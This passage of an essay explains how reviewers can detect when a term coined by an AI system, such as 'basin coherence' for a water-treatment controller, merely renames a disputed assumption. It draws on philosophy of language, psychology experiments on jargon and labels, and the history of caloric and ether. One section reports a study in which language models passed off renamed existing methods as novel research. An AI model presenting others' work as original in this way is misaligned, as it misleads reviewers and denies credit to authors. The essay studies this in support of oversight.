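A coined name can also make an assumption more attractive. Charles Stevenson described a similar effect for familiar words in "Persuasive Definitions" (*Mind*, 1938, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). In a persuasive definition, a speaker takes a word with strong emotional associations and changes what it describes while keeping the associations. ICAR's *Definition (4)* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and conversation and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and calls him a man of deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker has redefined "culture" to fit the friend, who then benefits from the word's favorable associations.

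Aberdein (1998, *Persuasive Definition*) describes a persuasive definition as one that changes a word's sense or reference but preserves its tone. He quotes a passage in which Aldous Huxley mocks brewers for praising "true temperance", meaning a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

A newly coined term has no earlier sense to change, so Stevenson's description does not quite fit it. Pruś and Aberdein (2022) report a closer match in *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* The philosopher Tadeusz Pawłowski also counted as persuasive those definitions that replace one term with another whose associations the author prefers, such as "people of God" for pariahs. Pruś and Aberdein would not call this persuasive definition, but the same kind of replacement occurs when "passed 500 simulated runs" becomes "basin coherence". Psychologists have tested how much such labels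 sway readers.

Philosophers disagree about whether persuasive definition is always a fault. Pruś and Aberdein quote Richard Robinson, who called it "at best a mistake and at worst a lie", and contrast him with Douglas Walton, who treated it as a kind of argument that people can assess like any other. Aberdein thinks it legitimate only if the author makes clear which theory the new definition comes from and justifies the change. He would ask the author why the old word should take the new sense when a new word could be coined for it. If the term is already a coined one, a reviewer can ask why it contains a familiar word. If the AI system has no good answer, the operators can write X instead, as in the placeholder test.

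### A procedure for finding a renamed assumption

A neutral name removes the flattery but leaves the assumption in place. The reviewer can look for it in five steps:

1. Write down, in base vocabulary, the assumption that was in dispute before the concept appeared.
2. Separate the concept's definition from its bridging claims.
3. Restate each bridging claim without the concept, writing in the definition if there is one.
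4. Ask whether someone who rejects the assumption could accept the restatement without changing their mind.
5. Ask what evidence supports the restatement, other than the conclusion itself.

The first step works best before the reviewer studies the argument, because a reviewer who has read ten pages about basin coherence may start to describe the dispute in those terms. The bridging claims in the second step include any claim that some piece of evidence shows the concept is present. A reviewer who leaves these claims out would miss the version of the argument that builds safety into the definition.

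If the answer at step 4 is no, the concept only renames the disputed assumption. Step 5 shows how much this matters, since there may still be good evidence for the assumption.

For version A, the disputed assumption is that a controller that handles simulated disturbances will also handle kinds that nobody has simulated. Once the concept is replaced by its definition, the bridging claim is the same assumption, applied to controllers that passed the 500 runs. The sceptical operator could not accept the claim without giving up the objection. The claim adds only the number 500, and the operator never complained that there had been too few runs. The 500 runs are not evidence for the claim either, because they tested only simulated disturbances.

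The AI system might find evidence elsewhere. Suppose 30 earlier controllers passed the same 500 runs and were then installed at plants where a sensor sent false readings, which never happens in the simulator. If all 30 kept chlorine within limits, the operator has some reason to reconsider. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate of such controllers, calculated as for the 500 runs, is about 9.5 percent. This result is modest and covers only false readings, but it bears directly on the disputed assumption, and the AI system could present it without mentioning basin coherence.

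Version D has the same disputed assumption, but its bridging claims together amount to a new claim, that controllers with high readings stay within limits, as the Ramsey sentence showed. The sceptical operator can accept this claim and still think that passing the simulator's tests is a poor guide to new kinds of disturbance, because a high reading is not the same as a clean simulation record. Engineers also tested the claim on fresh disturbances, which gives it some support.

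This verdict depends on how the engineers took their readings and chose their tests. If they calculated the reading by counting clean runs in the simulator, "has a high reading" means "passed", and step 4 gives the same answer as for version A. If the fresh disturbances came from the old simulator, the argument still relies on the disputed assumption.

### Chalmers's method of elimination

The third step adapts a technique for settling disputes between people. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if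 it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, then behind it, then to its left. People who accept both statements can only disagree about the phrase "go round".

Many disputed words have no clear definitions to compare, so Chalmers proposes what he calls the method of elimination. To test whether a dispute over a sentence S is only about the word T:

1. Bar the use of T.
2. Look for a sentence S′, in the remaining vocabulary, on which the parties disagree about more than words, and whose dispute is part of the dispute over S.
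3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is, unless the parties have run out of words in which to state their disagreement.

He applies this to free will. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism is true, that is, even if earlier events fix everything people do. Incompatibilists deny this. When they can't use the term "free will", the two sides may still disagree about whether anyone could be morally responsible if determinism were true, which suggests that their dispute is substantive. Or they may agree that determinism allows some degree of moral responsibility but not a higher degree, such as one that would justify retributive punishment. In that case they probably disagree only about which degree the words "free will" require.

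Chalmers notes that the method also helps with a claim made by one person, since a compatibilist who can't use the term "free will" will state the thesis more clearly. To apply it to a single argument, the reviewer bars the coined term and takes the role of a sceptic who rejects the disputed assumption. The reviewer then looks for a sentence on which the sceptic and the AI system still disagree.

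A disagreement that survives suggests that the argument was worth having, but the reviewer's conclusion depends on what the disagreement is about. If it is about the assumption from step 1, the concept renamed that assumption. If it is about something else, such as whether high readings predict safety, the concept added new content. If no disagreement survives, the AI system used "safe" to mean only something the sceptic had already granted, such as that the controller handles simulated disturbances.

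Chalmers's rule for when one dispute is part of another also needs adjusting. He suggests, as a rough guide, that the dispute over S′ is part of the dispute over S if reasonable parties who came to agree on S′, whether they accepted or rejected it, would then agree on S. In version A, if both sides accepted that success in the simulator carries over to new kinds of disturbance, they would agree that the controller is safe. But if both rejected it, they would agree only that the runs had not shown the controller to be safe, and they could still disagree about whether it is. The reviewer should therefore ask whether agreement on the sentence would settle whether the argument works, even if it wouldn't settle whether the conclusion is true.

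### The taboo technique

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, gives similar advice in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He names the technique after Taboo, a party game in which players get a partner to guess a word without using it or several related words. In his example, Albert and Barry disagree about whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. When they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it produces no auditory experience, so each can accept the other's statement.

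Yudkowsky also applies the technique to a single argument, the textbook syllogism that all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and therefore Socrates is mortal. If "human" means "mortal featherless biped", the second premise becomes "Socrates is a mortal featherless biped". The syllogism then has the same fault as the argument about the syrup, because anyone who wondered whether Socrates was mortal would have to settle that before accepting the second premise.

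Chalmers mostly discusses words that make people seem to disagree, but barring a word can also reveal that people only seemed to agree. Yudkowsky suspects that a group of futurists who all expect artificial intelligence within thirty years would disagree about a lot if they had to describe what they expected to see without using the term. A reviewer who accepts "basin-coherent controllers are safe" may also only seem to agree, because they have pictured a much stronger property than the AI system's evidence supports.

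He advises describing what people would observe and the mechanism that would produce it. The operators can ask the AI system to explain, without using "basin coherence", what will happen to the chlorine if a sensor reads twice the true level for ten minutes. If it replies that the controller ignores any reading that rises faster than chlorine can and keeps to its last dose, an engineer can check that claim in the software. If it can reply only that the controller did well in the simulator, its answer still relies on the disputed assumption.

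### Substitutes that hide the same assumption

An AI system may avoid a banned word by substituting another that serves the same purpose, such as saying that the controller has "dynamic integrity". Yudkowsky's *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, on Read the Sequences, forbids synonyms and any other new word or phrase that would play the same role. Chalmers suggests barring undisputed synonyms along with the original term, and repeating the method on any new word that looks suspicious.

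These rules do not catch a disputed assumption stated in familiar words. Suppose the AI system replaces its bridging claim with "the simulated disturbances are representative of those at the plant". The operators know every word, but if "representative" means that a controller that handles the simulated disturbances will also handle the real ones, the sentence is the disputed assumption. Step 4 should catch it, because the sceptic would reject it.

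The AI system may also object that passing 500 runs is not what basin coherence really is. Chalmers considers a similar objection from philosophers who agree about everything except which of two properties deserves the name "physicalism". He argues that nothing important about the world depends on the answer, although it may matter to people who study language. The objection is even weaker for a coined word, which has no established use. If the AI system has a stronger property in mind, it can state it, and the reviewer can give that property a separate name and start again at step 2.

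### Bedrock concepts

Some claims may be impossible to restate without the disputed term or a near-synonym. Suppose two people agree about how a mouse behaves and how its brain works but disagree about whether it is conscious. If they bar "conscious" and near-synonyms such as "has experiences", they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers calls concepts of this kind bedrock and does not conclude that the dispute is verbal. His candidates include consciousness, the moral "ought" and existence. An AI system could therefore object that basin coherence is bedrock, and that a reviewer's inability to restate the concept should not count against it.

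Chalmers thinks people can seldom make this defence. If two people agree on everything else about an object and still dispute whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word. He suggests that even spin and charge, which may be fundamental properties of matter, are not bedrock concepts, because physicists can restate a dispute about a particle's spin as one about the roles of the particle and its properties. Basin coherence is much more like spin than consciousness. The operators care about it because it supposedly helps keep chlorine within limits, and they can describe that role without using the name.

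Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that the idea of bedrock makes it too easy to treat philosophical disputes as more than verbal. He develops an example from Chalmers in which two apples lie on a table. Humans count two objects, while Martians count three because they regard any two things as together making up a third. The two sides could agree to speak of "h-objects" and "m-objects". But if each side has its own basic concept of existence, the humans may still insist that there are really only two objects. Cohnitz thinks the two sides would still be talking past each other, even though neither could put the difference into words.

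An AI system and a human reviewer might be in that position, and they could not tell from a failed restatement whether they shared a basic concept or had two different ones. Either way, the reviewer still has no reason to accept the conclusion. Calling the concept basic can answer the charge that it only renames the disputed assumption, but it is not evidence that the chlorine will stay within limits.

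### Names for unknown causes

The procedure could also wrongly reject a name for a cause nobody has identified yet. Opium makes people sleep, relieves pain and slows the gut. A doctor who proposed that a single ingredient caused all three effects would have told the examiners more than Molière's candidate did, even without knowing what the ingredient was. Chemists could have looked for it, and they eventually isolated morphine, which has all three effects.

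Suppose engineers study 80 controllers. Half recover quickly from a pump failure, half tolerate a false sensor reading, and half settle at the right dose without swinging above and below it. If these traits were independent, about 10 controllers would have all three. If the engineers find 30, something probably links the traits, and "basin coherence" would be a reasonable name for it.

A reviewer who restated the bridging claims one at a time would get "the controller has whatever makes it recover quickly", "the controller has whatever makes it tolerate a false reading", and so on. Each looks like a dormitive virtue. Restated together, as claims about the same property, they suggest that a controller with two of the traits will probably have the third. Someone who distrusts the simulator could accept this prediction, and engineers could test it on controllers outside the original 80. In step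 3, the reviewer therefore has to treat bridging claims that share a concept as a group.

The pattern would not prove a single cause, because one manufacturer may install three separate features in all its controllers. Engineers could test for one by disabling one feature and checking whether the other two traits disappear with it. Until they do, the name stands for a hypothesis, and the AI system should not use it as though it referred to a known property.

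### Renamed methods in AI-written research

Researchers have found AI systems giving new names to existing methods. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in language processing to examine 50 research documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 36 of these, all proposals on 12 topics in the experts' own fields. The other 14 were examples that earlier research teams had published to showcase their systems. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate such documents for novelty, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to presume plagiarism and look for the source.

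The experts scored each document from 1, for a completely original proposal, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the supposed sources whether they agreed. These researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. Including the cases in which no author could be reached raises the figure to 36 percent. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

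One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how unsure a language model is of its answers. Every part of the method matched part of a 2023 paper. The proposal had a "resonance graph" in place of that paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard term for a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Experts in the earlier study had reviewed the proposal without noticing the match.

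Renaming an idea mainly makes its source harder to find. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested whether language models could detect the copying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised the match about 89 percent of the time when they were given a proposal and its source together. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 68.5 percent and Claude's to 51.3 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they were tested on.

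One disguised proposal renamed "impactful token analysis" as "dynamic sequence simulation" but kept the same numbers. In both documents, the method was supposed to extend a model's capacity from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads) with one day of training on a single graphics processor. A reviewer who suspects renaming can therefore ignore the author's term and search for a plain description of the procedure and for its numbers.

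The 24 percent figure describes models from 2024, not current systems. It is also hard to judge how high the figure is, because the experts did not search human-written proposals in the same way. The instructions encouraged them to find matches, and in four cases the source's authors lowered a score by two points or more. Still, anyone can check the confirmed cases by comparing the documents, so those cases do not depend on the experts' suspicions. A reviewer who looks for a disputed assumption under a new name may also find one too readily, and can reduce that risk by letting the AI system explain how its bridging claim differs from the assumption.

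A renamed method is a different problem from a renamed assumption. Whoever coined "resonance graph" took credit for other people's work, but the method may be as good as the original. Identifying the source can even give a reviewer more confidence in the method, because the earlier paper's experiments also support it. If a reviewer instead discovers that "basin coherence" stands for a contested assumption, the argument lacks support it seemed to have, whether or not anyone had thought of the assumption before.

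Renaming an idea can hide both its inventors and its critics. Suppose basin coherence turned out to be an old test that engineers had abandoned because controllers that passed it kept failing when sensors sent false readings. An operator who searched for objections under the new name would find none.

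## How good are people at telling which concepts do the work?

Testing a concept by deleting or replacing it takes time, so a reviewer may hope to notice without a test that a term adds nothing. To study whether people can do this, psychologists have written two versions of an explanation, one with an extra term or sentence that doesn't affect its logic, and asked readers to rate them. Readers who saw that the addition contributed nothing would rate the two versions alike. The history of science also offers evidence, because scientists have made good predictions with theories about substances that turned out not to exist, and philosophers have since tried to work out what the concepts of those substances contributed.

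### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008). They used 18 findings from psychology, including the "curse of knowledge", which is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people find it hard to take the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a version that mentioned brain scans and attributed the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. This added where in the brain something happened, but not why.

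The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts, who rated the explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The neuroscience raised novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations. Taking a class apparently did not prevent the effect in students, though there were only 22 of them.

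Adding neuroscience also makes an explanation longer, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that its 322 participants preferred longer explanations. Several studies have since shown that length alone doesn't account for the effect. The effect also isn't limited to neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) describes an earlier experiment that covered six sciences and added irrelevant language from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. Readers preferred the explanations with the added language across the sciences, and the preference was somewhat stronger when neuroscience was added to a psychology explanation.

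In a later study, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected 1,624 ratings of explanations for the same 18 findings from 430 people, who ranged from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The added neuroscience raised ratings among people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise grew. The researchers departed from their preregistered plan in some ways, such as recruiting fewer than the 1,000 participants they had hoped for and keeping people who rated fewer than four explanations.

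Väth and colleagues' more worrying result, which has nothing to do with neuroscience, is that bad explanations received an average rating of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to +3, although they explained nothing. Good explanations averaged only 0.89. Expertise didn't significantly widen the gap, and some experienced academics gave mere restatements two or three points. Ratings also varied about as much from one finding to another as they did between good and bad explanations. Other researchers have found that experts do better. In one study that Väth and colleagues cite, experts gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. Expertise can therefore help, but it doesn't reliably protect people even against circular explanations.

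Väth and colleagues also report a classroom exercise in which 887 students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one. The result varied a lot from year to year and became stable only after about 400 students had taken part, so a single small experiment on this subject that uses only one example can mislead.

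The overall effect seems to be real but modest. A 2024 meta-analysis of 60 experiments with more than 13,000 people, which Väth and colleagues cite in support of their own result, found an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation among laypeople. The effect was larger on readers' satisfaction or sense of understanding (0.28) than on whether they agreed with what they read (0.09). This difference is reassuring, because a reviewer who merely enjoys an explanation more does less damage than one who approves a controller because of it. However, the analysts divided the experiments this way only after looking at the data, and 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement tested pictures of brains, which generally have less effect than text.

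### Brain images and earlier beliefs

In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers found the reasoning in a science article more credible when a brain image accompanied it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result and failed, so they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with McCabe and Castel's, the image had little or no effect. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also argued that a brain image can convey information that the alternatives in such an experiment leave out, and that readers who give it more weight for that reason are not being misled.

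Neuroscience also fails to persuade people who dislike its conclusion. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, showed 150 people a newspaper article about an invented brain-scanning study that found either that the death penalty deters crime or that it doesn't. Participants rated the neuroscience highly when the result agreed with their own view and poorly when it didn't. A second experiment, with 149 people and an article about abortion, had the same outcome.

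This is a reason to doubt that sceptical reviewers will catch decorative concepts. Without looking at what "basin coherence" does in the argument, an operator who distrusts the controller may dismiss the concept even in version C, where it is shorthand for a condition that an engineer can check, and an operator who already likes the controller may accept it in version A.

### Invented labels

Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found in *The explanatory effect of a label* that a word nobody has heard before can make an explanation more satisfying, even though it has none of the prestige of neuroscience. In one story, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokes that he should. Half the participants read that Randy did it because he has a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half read that he has "Depathapy", a tendency to do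 those same things. The researchers invented the word and used it for four quite different tendencies.

Among 160 people, seeing the name raised average satisfaction from 3.40 to 4.40 on a scale from 1 to 7, although people learned from it only that the tendency had a name. Those who saw the name also blamed Randy less, thought others with the tendency were more likely to behave as he did, and were more inclined to believe that the tendency had the same cause in everyone who had it.

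Giffin and colleagues then varied the wording to find out why the name made a difference. In a second experiment, both versions called the tendency "a condition", and the name still helped (an average of 4.39 with it and 3.58 without). In a third, both versions said that the condition *causes* the tendency. The paper's table gives averages of 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The table may contain an error, because the paper's statistical tests imply an average of about 4.3 without the name, which would mean the name gave no advantage. With either average, the name mattered much less once the explanation mentioned a cause.

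The researchers concluded that people treat a name as a sign that some underlying cause exists. If they are right, Molière's examiners were not just being foolish when they applauded the dormitive virtue, and readers supply a bridging claim that the author never made. If an AI system writes "the controller has basin coherence", many readers will assume that a single feature of the controller keeps the chlorine steady. Because the system never stated this, readers are unlikely to ask for evidence.

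Researchers in Moscow repeated the first experiment with 314 people in a paper with the same title as the original, *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022). The name again made explanations more satisfying, but it accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 7 percent in the original. It did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause, which counts against Giffin and colleagues' account of why names have this effect. The Moscow researchers suggest instead that a medical-sounding word leads readers to classify the behaviour as an illness and apply what they already believe about illnesses.

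In a second experiment, 133 students answered the questions a week after reading the story. Those who had seen the name tended to forget it and write "disease" or "kleptomania" instead. The name's effect on satisfaction with the explanation was no longer significant, though the experiment was too small to show that the effect had gone. The name did still affect how far students generalised from the story to other people. A reviewer who reads about basin coherence may similarly remember a week later only that the controller was "stable", a familiar word that implies more than the AI system showed.

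### Labels that other people use

Readers also care whether a label is in general use. In *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman wrote stories in which a psychiatrist asks why a patient has unfounded worries about parasites, and a colleague answers that the patient has "perreptophobia". In one version, the colleagues had found that mental health experts already accepted the name. In the other, they had found no record of the problem and made the name up themselves. Both versions said that nothing else was known about perreptophobia, so the answer was equally uninformative in each.

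Laypeople thought a label was a better answer when it was in common use. They did so even when the story said that the symptoms occurred together by accident, and common use made people more inclined to believe in a shared cause that the story had ruled out. Mental health experts generally rated empty labels poorly but still preferred the common ones. When the researchers drew attention to the difference between the versions, the experts lost this preference but the laypeople did not.

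In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman (2025) found the same pattern in American politics. In four experiments, Democrats and Republicans rated a circular explanation as more informative if either party's supporters used its label than if nobody did. They found it most persuasive if their own party's supporters used the label.

A term that an AI system has just coined should be at a disadvantage here because no community uses it, but this may not last. If the operators repeat "basin coherence" in meetings, and it then appears in manuals and other AI systems' reports, it will seem more informative even though nobody has learned anything about it. To guard against this, a reviewer could list the evidence for each bridging claim when the term first appears, then check later whether the list has grown.

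### Jargon and gaps in an explanation

Jargon improves only some explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine preregistered experiments, with 6,698 people, on when it helps. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular answer was that crushing the sweets can result in visible light. A complete answer was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and the sweet absorbs energy from the discharge and then gives it off as light. The researchers then added technical phrases about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves.

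The extra jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points, from an average of about 2.8. It made no detectable difference to complete explanations, and jargon that replaced plain words made those less satisfying. Readers could tell that the plain circular explanations had gaps, but they assumed that jargon filled those gaps, even when the researchers had invented it, for instance by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis".

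This combination is a problem for reviewers because a coined term helps an argument most where a step is missing, which is where reviewers most need to notice something wrong. In version A, "basin coherence" covers a missing step.

Cruz and Lombrozo avoid calling these readers irrational. Someone who doesn't understand "base excision repair" can reasonably suppose that biologists do, and can treat the phrase as a placeholder for the biologists' knowledge. This is a fair defence of trusting a textbook, but it doesn't apply to a concept that an AI system has just coined, because no community of experts understands it.

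When people tried to use an explanation, they noticed some of the gaps that jargon had hidden. In one experiment, participants had to answer a follow-up question that they could answer only if the explanation was complete, and the advantage that jargon gave to circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another, participants wrote their own explanation of the phenomenon, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

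Neither intervention removed the effect, and the second still let people repeat the jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo examined a group who had written good explanations after reading ones with jargon, and found that 22 percent of their texts still contained jargon. Another 421 readers rated those texts more highly than texts by people who had never seen the jargon. A reviewer who restates the AI system's argument for a colleague and keeps the phrase "basin coherence" may therefore pass the illusion on. Chalmers's method of elimination avoids this by barring the term, whereas nobody in the experiment had to avoid the jargon.

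### Irrelevant mathematics

An equation can have the same effect as a technical word. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he asked 200 people with master's degrees or doctorates to rate the research in two published abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects a person's chances of finding a job. He chose one abstract at random and added a final sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

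On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the other. The advantage depended on the reader's training:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation did not impress people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. Eriksson also reports no effect for medicine, but that group had only 16 people, too few to tell. Their results are compatible with an advantage of anywhere from about −5 to 11 points, a range that includes the figure for the humanities. General experience of research did not help, since the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

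The experiment used only two abstracts. It also had no group that saw an added sentence without mathematics, so some of the advantage may have come simply from the extra sentence. Eriksson also points out that he did not test whether it was mathematical training that protected the scientists. Still, in both his results and those on neuroscience, the expertise that helped was in the subject of the irrelevant material. No reviewer can have that kind of expertise in a concept that an AI system has only just coined.

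### Working and idle posits

Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on explanations that didn't affect them, so scientists who have spent whole careers on a theory might be better at telling which concepts its successes depended on. Philosophers have examined whether they are because of a dispute about scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is good reason to think them at least roughly true. In 1981, Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing, including theories about caloric, a fluid that supposedly made things hot, and the ether, a medium that supposedly carried light.

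Some realists replied that only parts of those theories had produced the successes. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Philip Kitcher distinguished two kinds of posits, the things a theory assumes to exist. Working posits occur in the reasoning that scientists use to solve problems. Presuppositional posits don't occur in that reasoning, but apparently must exist for the theory to be true. For Kitcher, a theory's success is evidence for its working posits but not for posits that contribute nothing to the success, which philosophers often call "idle".

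Stathis Psillos offered a criterion in *Scientific Realism* (1999). Suppose that a hypothesis H, together with the theory's other hypotheses and some background assumptions, yields a successful prediction. H was indispensable to that success if it meets two conditions:

1. The other hypotheses and the background assumptions don't yield the prediction without H.
2. No other available hypothesis that is consistent with them could replace H without loss. (Psillos excludes replacements that someone has made up merely to get the right answer.)

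The first condition is a deletion test, and the second is a substitution test. Philosophers of science and people who check software arrived at nearly the same two tests for different reasons.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Caloric theorists believed that heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that nobody could create or destroy. Its particles repelled each other and were attracted to ordinary matter. Some of the caloric in a body was sensible, meaning that a thermometer responded to it, and the rest was latent, or hidden. Pierre-Simon Laplace accepted this theory and used it to solve a problem that had been open for more than a century.

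Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound in air as √(P/ρ), where P is the air's pressure and ρ is its density. With modern values for air at 0°C, this gives about 280 metres per second, more than 15 percent below the true speed of about 331. He had in effect assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it.

Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too fast for heat to escape. The air gets warmer and pushes back harder than Newton had assumed, so the wave travels faster. Laplace thought compression forced latent caloric out into sensible form, like water from a squeezed sponge. He published the corrected formula in 1816.

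The calculation needs two quantities that people can measure. Let c_v be the caloric that warms a gram of air by one degree at constant density, and let c_p be the caloric that does so at constant pressure. In modern notation, with T for absolute temperature and Δ for a small change, it runs:

1. Raising the pressure by ΔP at constant density warms the air by TΔP/P, which takes c_v TΔP/P of caloric.
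2. Raising the density by Δρ at constant pressure means cooling the air by TΔρ/ρ, which removes c_p TΔρ/ρ of caloric.
3. A small change in both therefore alters the caloric by ΔQ = c_v TΔP/P − c_p TΔρ/ρ.
4. In a sound wave, caloric has no time to enter or leave, so ΔQ = 0. It follows that ΔP/Δρ = (c_p/c_v)(P/ρ).
5. The speed of sound is √(ΔP/Δρ), which is Newton's speed multiplied by √(c_p/c_v).

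For air, c_p/c_v is about 1.4, whose square root is about 1.18, and 280 × 1.18 is about 331. Laplace's formula was right even though caloric does not exist.

Deleting every line that mentions caloric removes the first four steps and the result with them, so the argument needs caloric according to the deletion test. The placeholder test is more informative. If we replace "caloric" with X throughout, the steps still follow. They require that warming a gram of air takes certain measured amounts of X, and that no X enters or leaves the air during a quick compression. They don't require X to be a fluid, to be weightless or to consist of particles that repel each other, so someone who thought heat was a motion of particles could have accepted every line.

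Caloric theorists also wrongly held that the pressure and density of a gram of air determine the total caloric it contains. The gas in an engine can return to its original pressure and density after taking in more heat than it gave out, because some of the heat has become work. But the calculation needs only the heat that enters or leaves during one small change, so we can replace "caloric" with "heat" in the modern sense and keep the result. Psillos likewise concluded that the prediction did not depend on heat being a substance.

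Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, disagreed in "Preservative Realism and Its Discontents" (2003). He argued that Laplace's reasoning did depend on caloric being a substance, because Laplace explained the warming of compressed air by the release of latent caloric. If we leave this out when explaining the success, we describe a derivation we would give today, which may differ from the one that persuaded Laplace.

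Both points seem right, because one is about whether the formula depends on caloric and the other is about whether caloric helped Laplace find it. The formula follows from premises that don't mention a fluid, and experimenters already knew that compressing air heats it. But Laplace may not have thought of the calculation without picturing caloric being squeezed out of the air. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a conclusion needs to know whether it depends on the concept. Whether the concept helped someone reach the conclusion matters more to a person asking if AI systems should keep coining concepts.

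### The ether

The ether contributed less than caloric in at least one famous success. In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light to a prize competition of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, deduced from the theory that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

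To derive the spot, we treat each point around the disc as a source of small waves and add up what arrives behind it. Every point on the edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves arrive there in step and reinforce each other. The calculation uses distances and wavelengths, but not the density or stiffness of a medium, or even the assumption that there is one, so here we can delete the ether and the argument still works. Kitcher gives the ether as his main example of a presuppositional posit.

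When Fresnel later worked out how much light glass reflects, he did reason from mechanical assumptions about the ether, and physicists still use the equations he obtained. The same concept can therefore contribute to one of a theory's successes and not to another.

### Sorting with hindsight

Because we now know that caloric and the ether don't exist, it is easy to conclude that they contributed nothing to the success of the theories that included them. Kyle Stanford based an objection to scientific realism on this in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Realists use present-day science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes. It is therefore unsurprising that the two sets of parts match, and the match is not evidence that success points to truth.

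Stanford also argued that the scientists concerned could not have made the distinction at the time. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations for electricity and magnetism are still used though physicists have abandoned the ether, wrote in the 1870s that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets. He thought that energy travelling between bodies had to be in something, so he would not have counted the ether among the idle parts of his theory.

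Psillos's second condition has the same difficulty, because it concerns "available" replacements for a hypothesis, and what is available changes over time. Physicists in 1816 had only a sketchy alternative to caloric, but by 1860 they had a well-developed theory of heat as motion.

Peter Vickers replied in "A Confrontation of Convergent Realism" (2013) that realists have set themselves a harder task than they need to. To answer Laudan's examples, they only have to show that the posits scientists later rejected were not responsible for a theory's success. They don't have to identify the posits that were. He also proposed a way to find some idle content in advance. We take a posit used in a step of a derivation and ask whether some weaker claim that it implies would be enough for that step. If so, whatever the posit asserts beyond the weaker claim was idle in that derivation.

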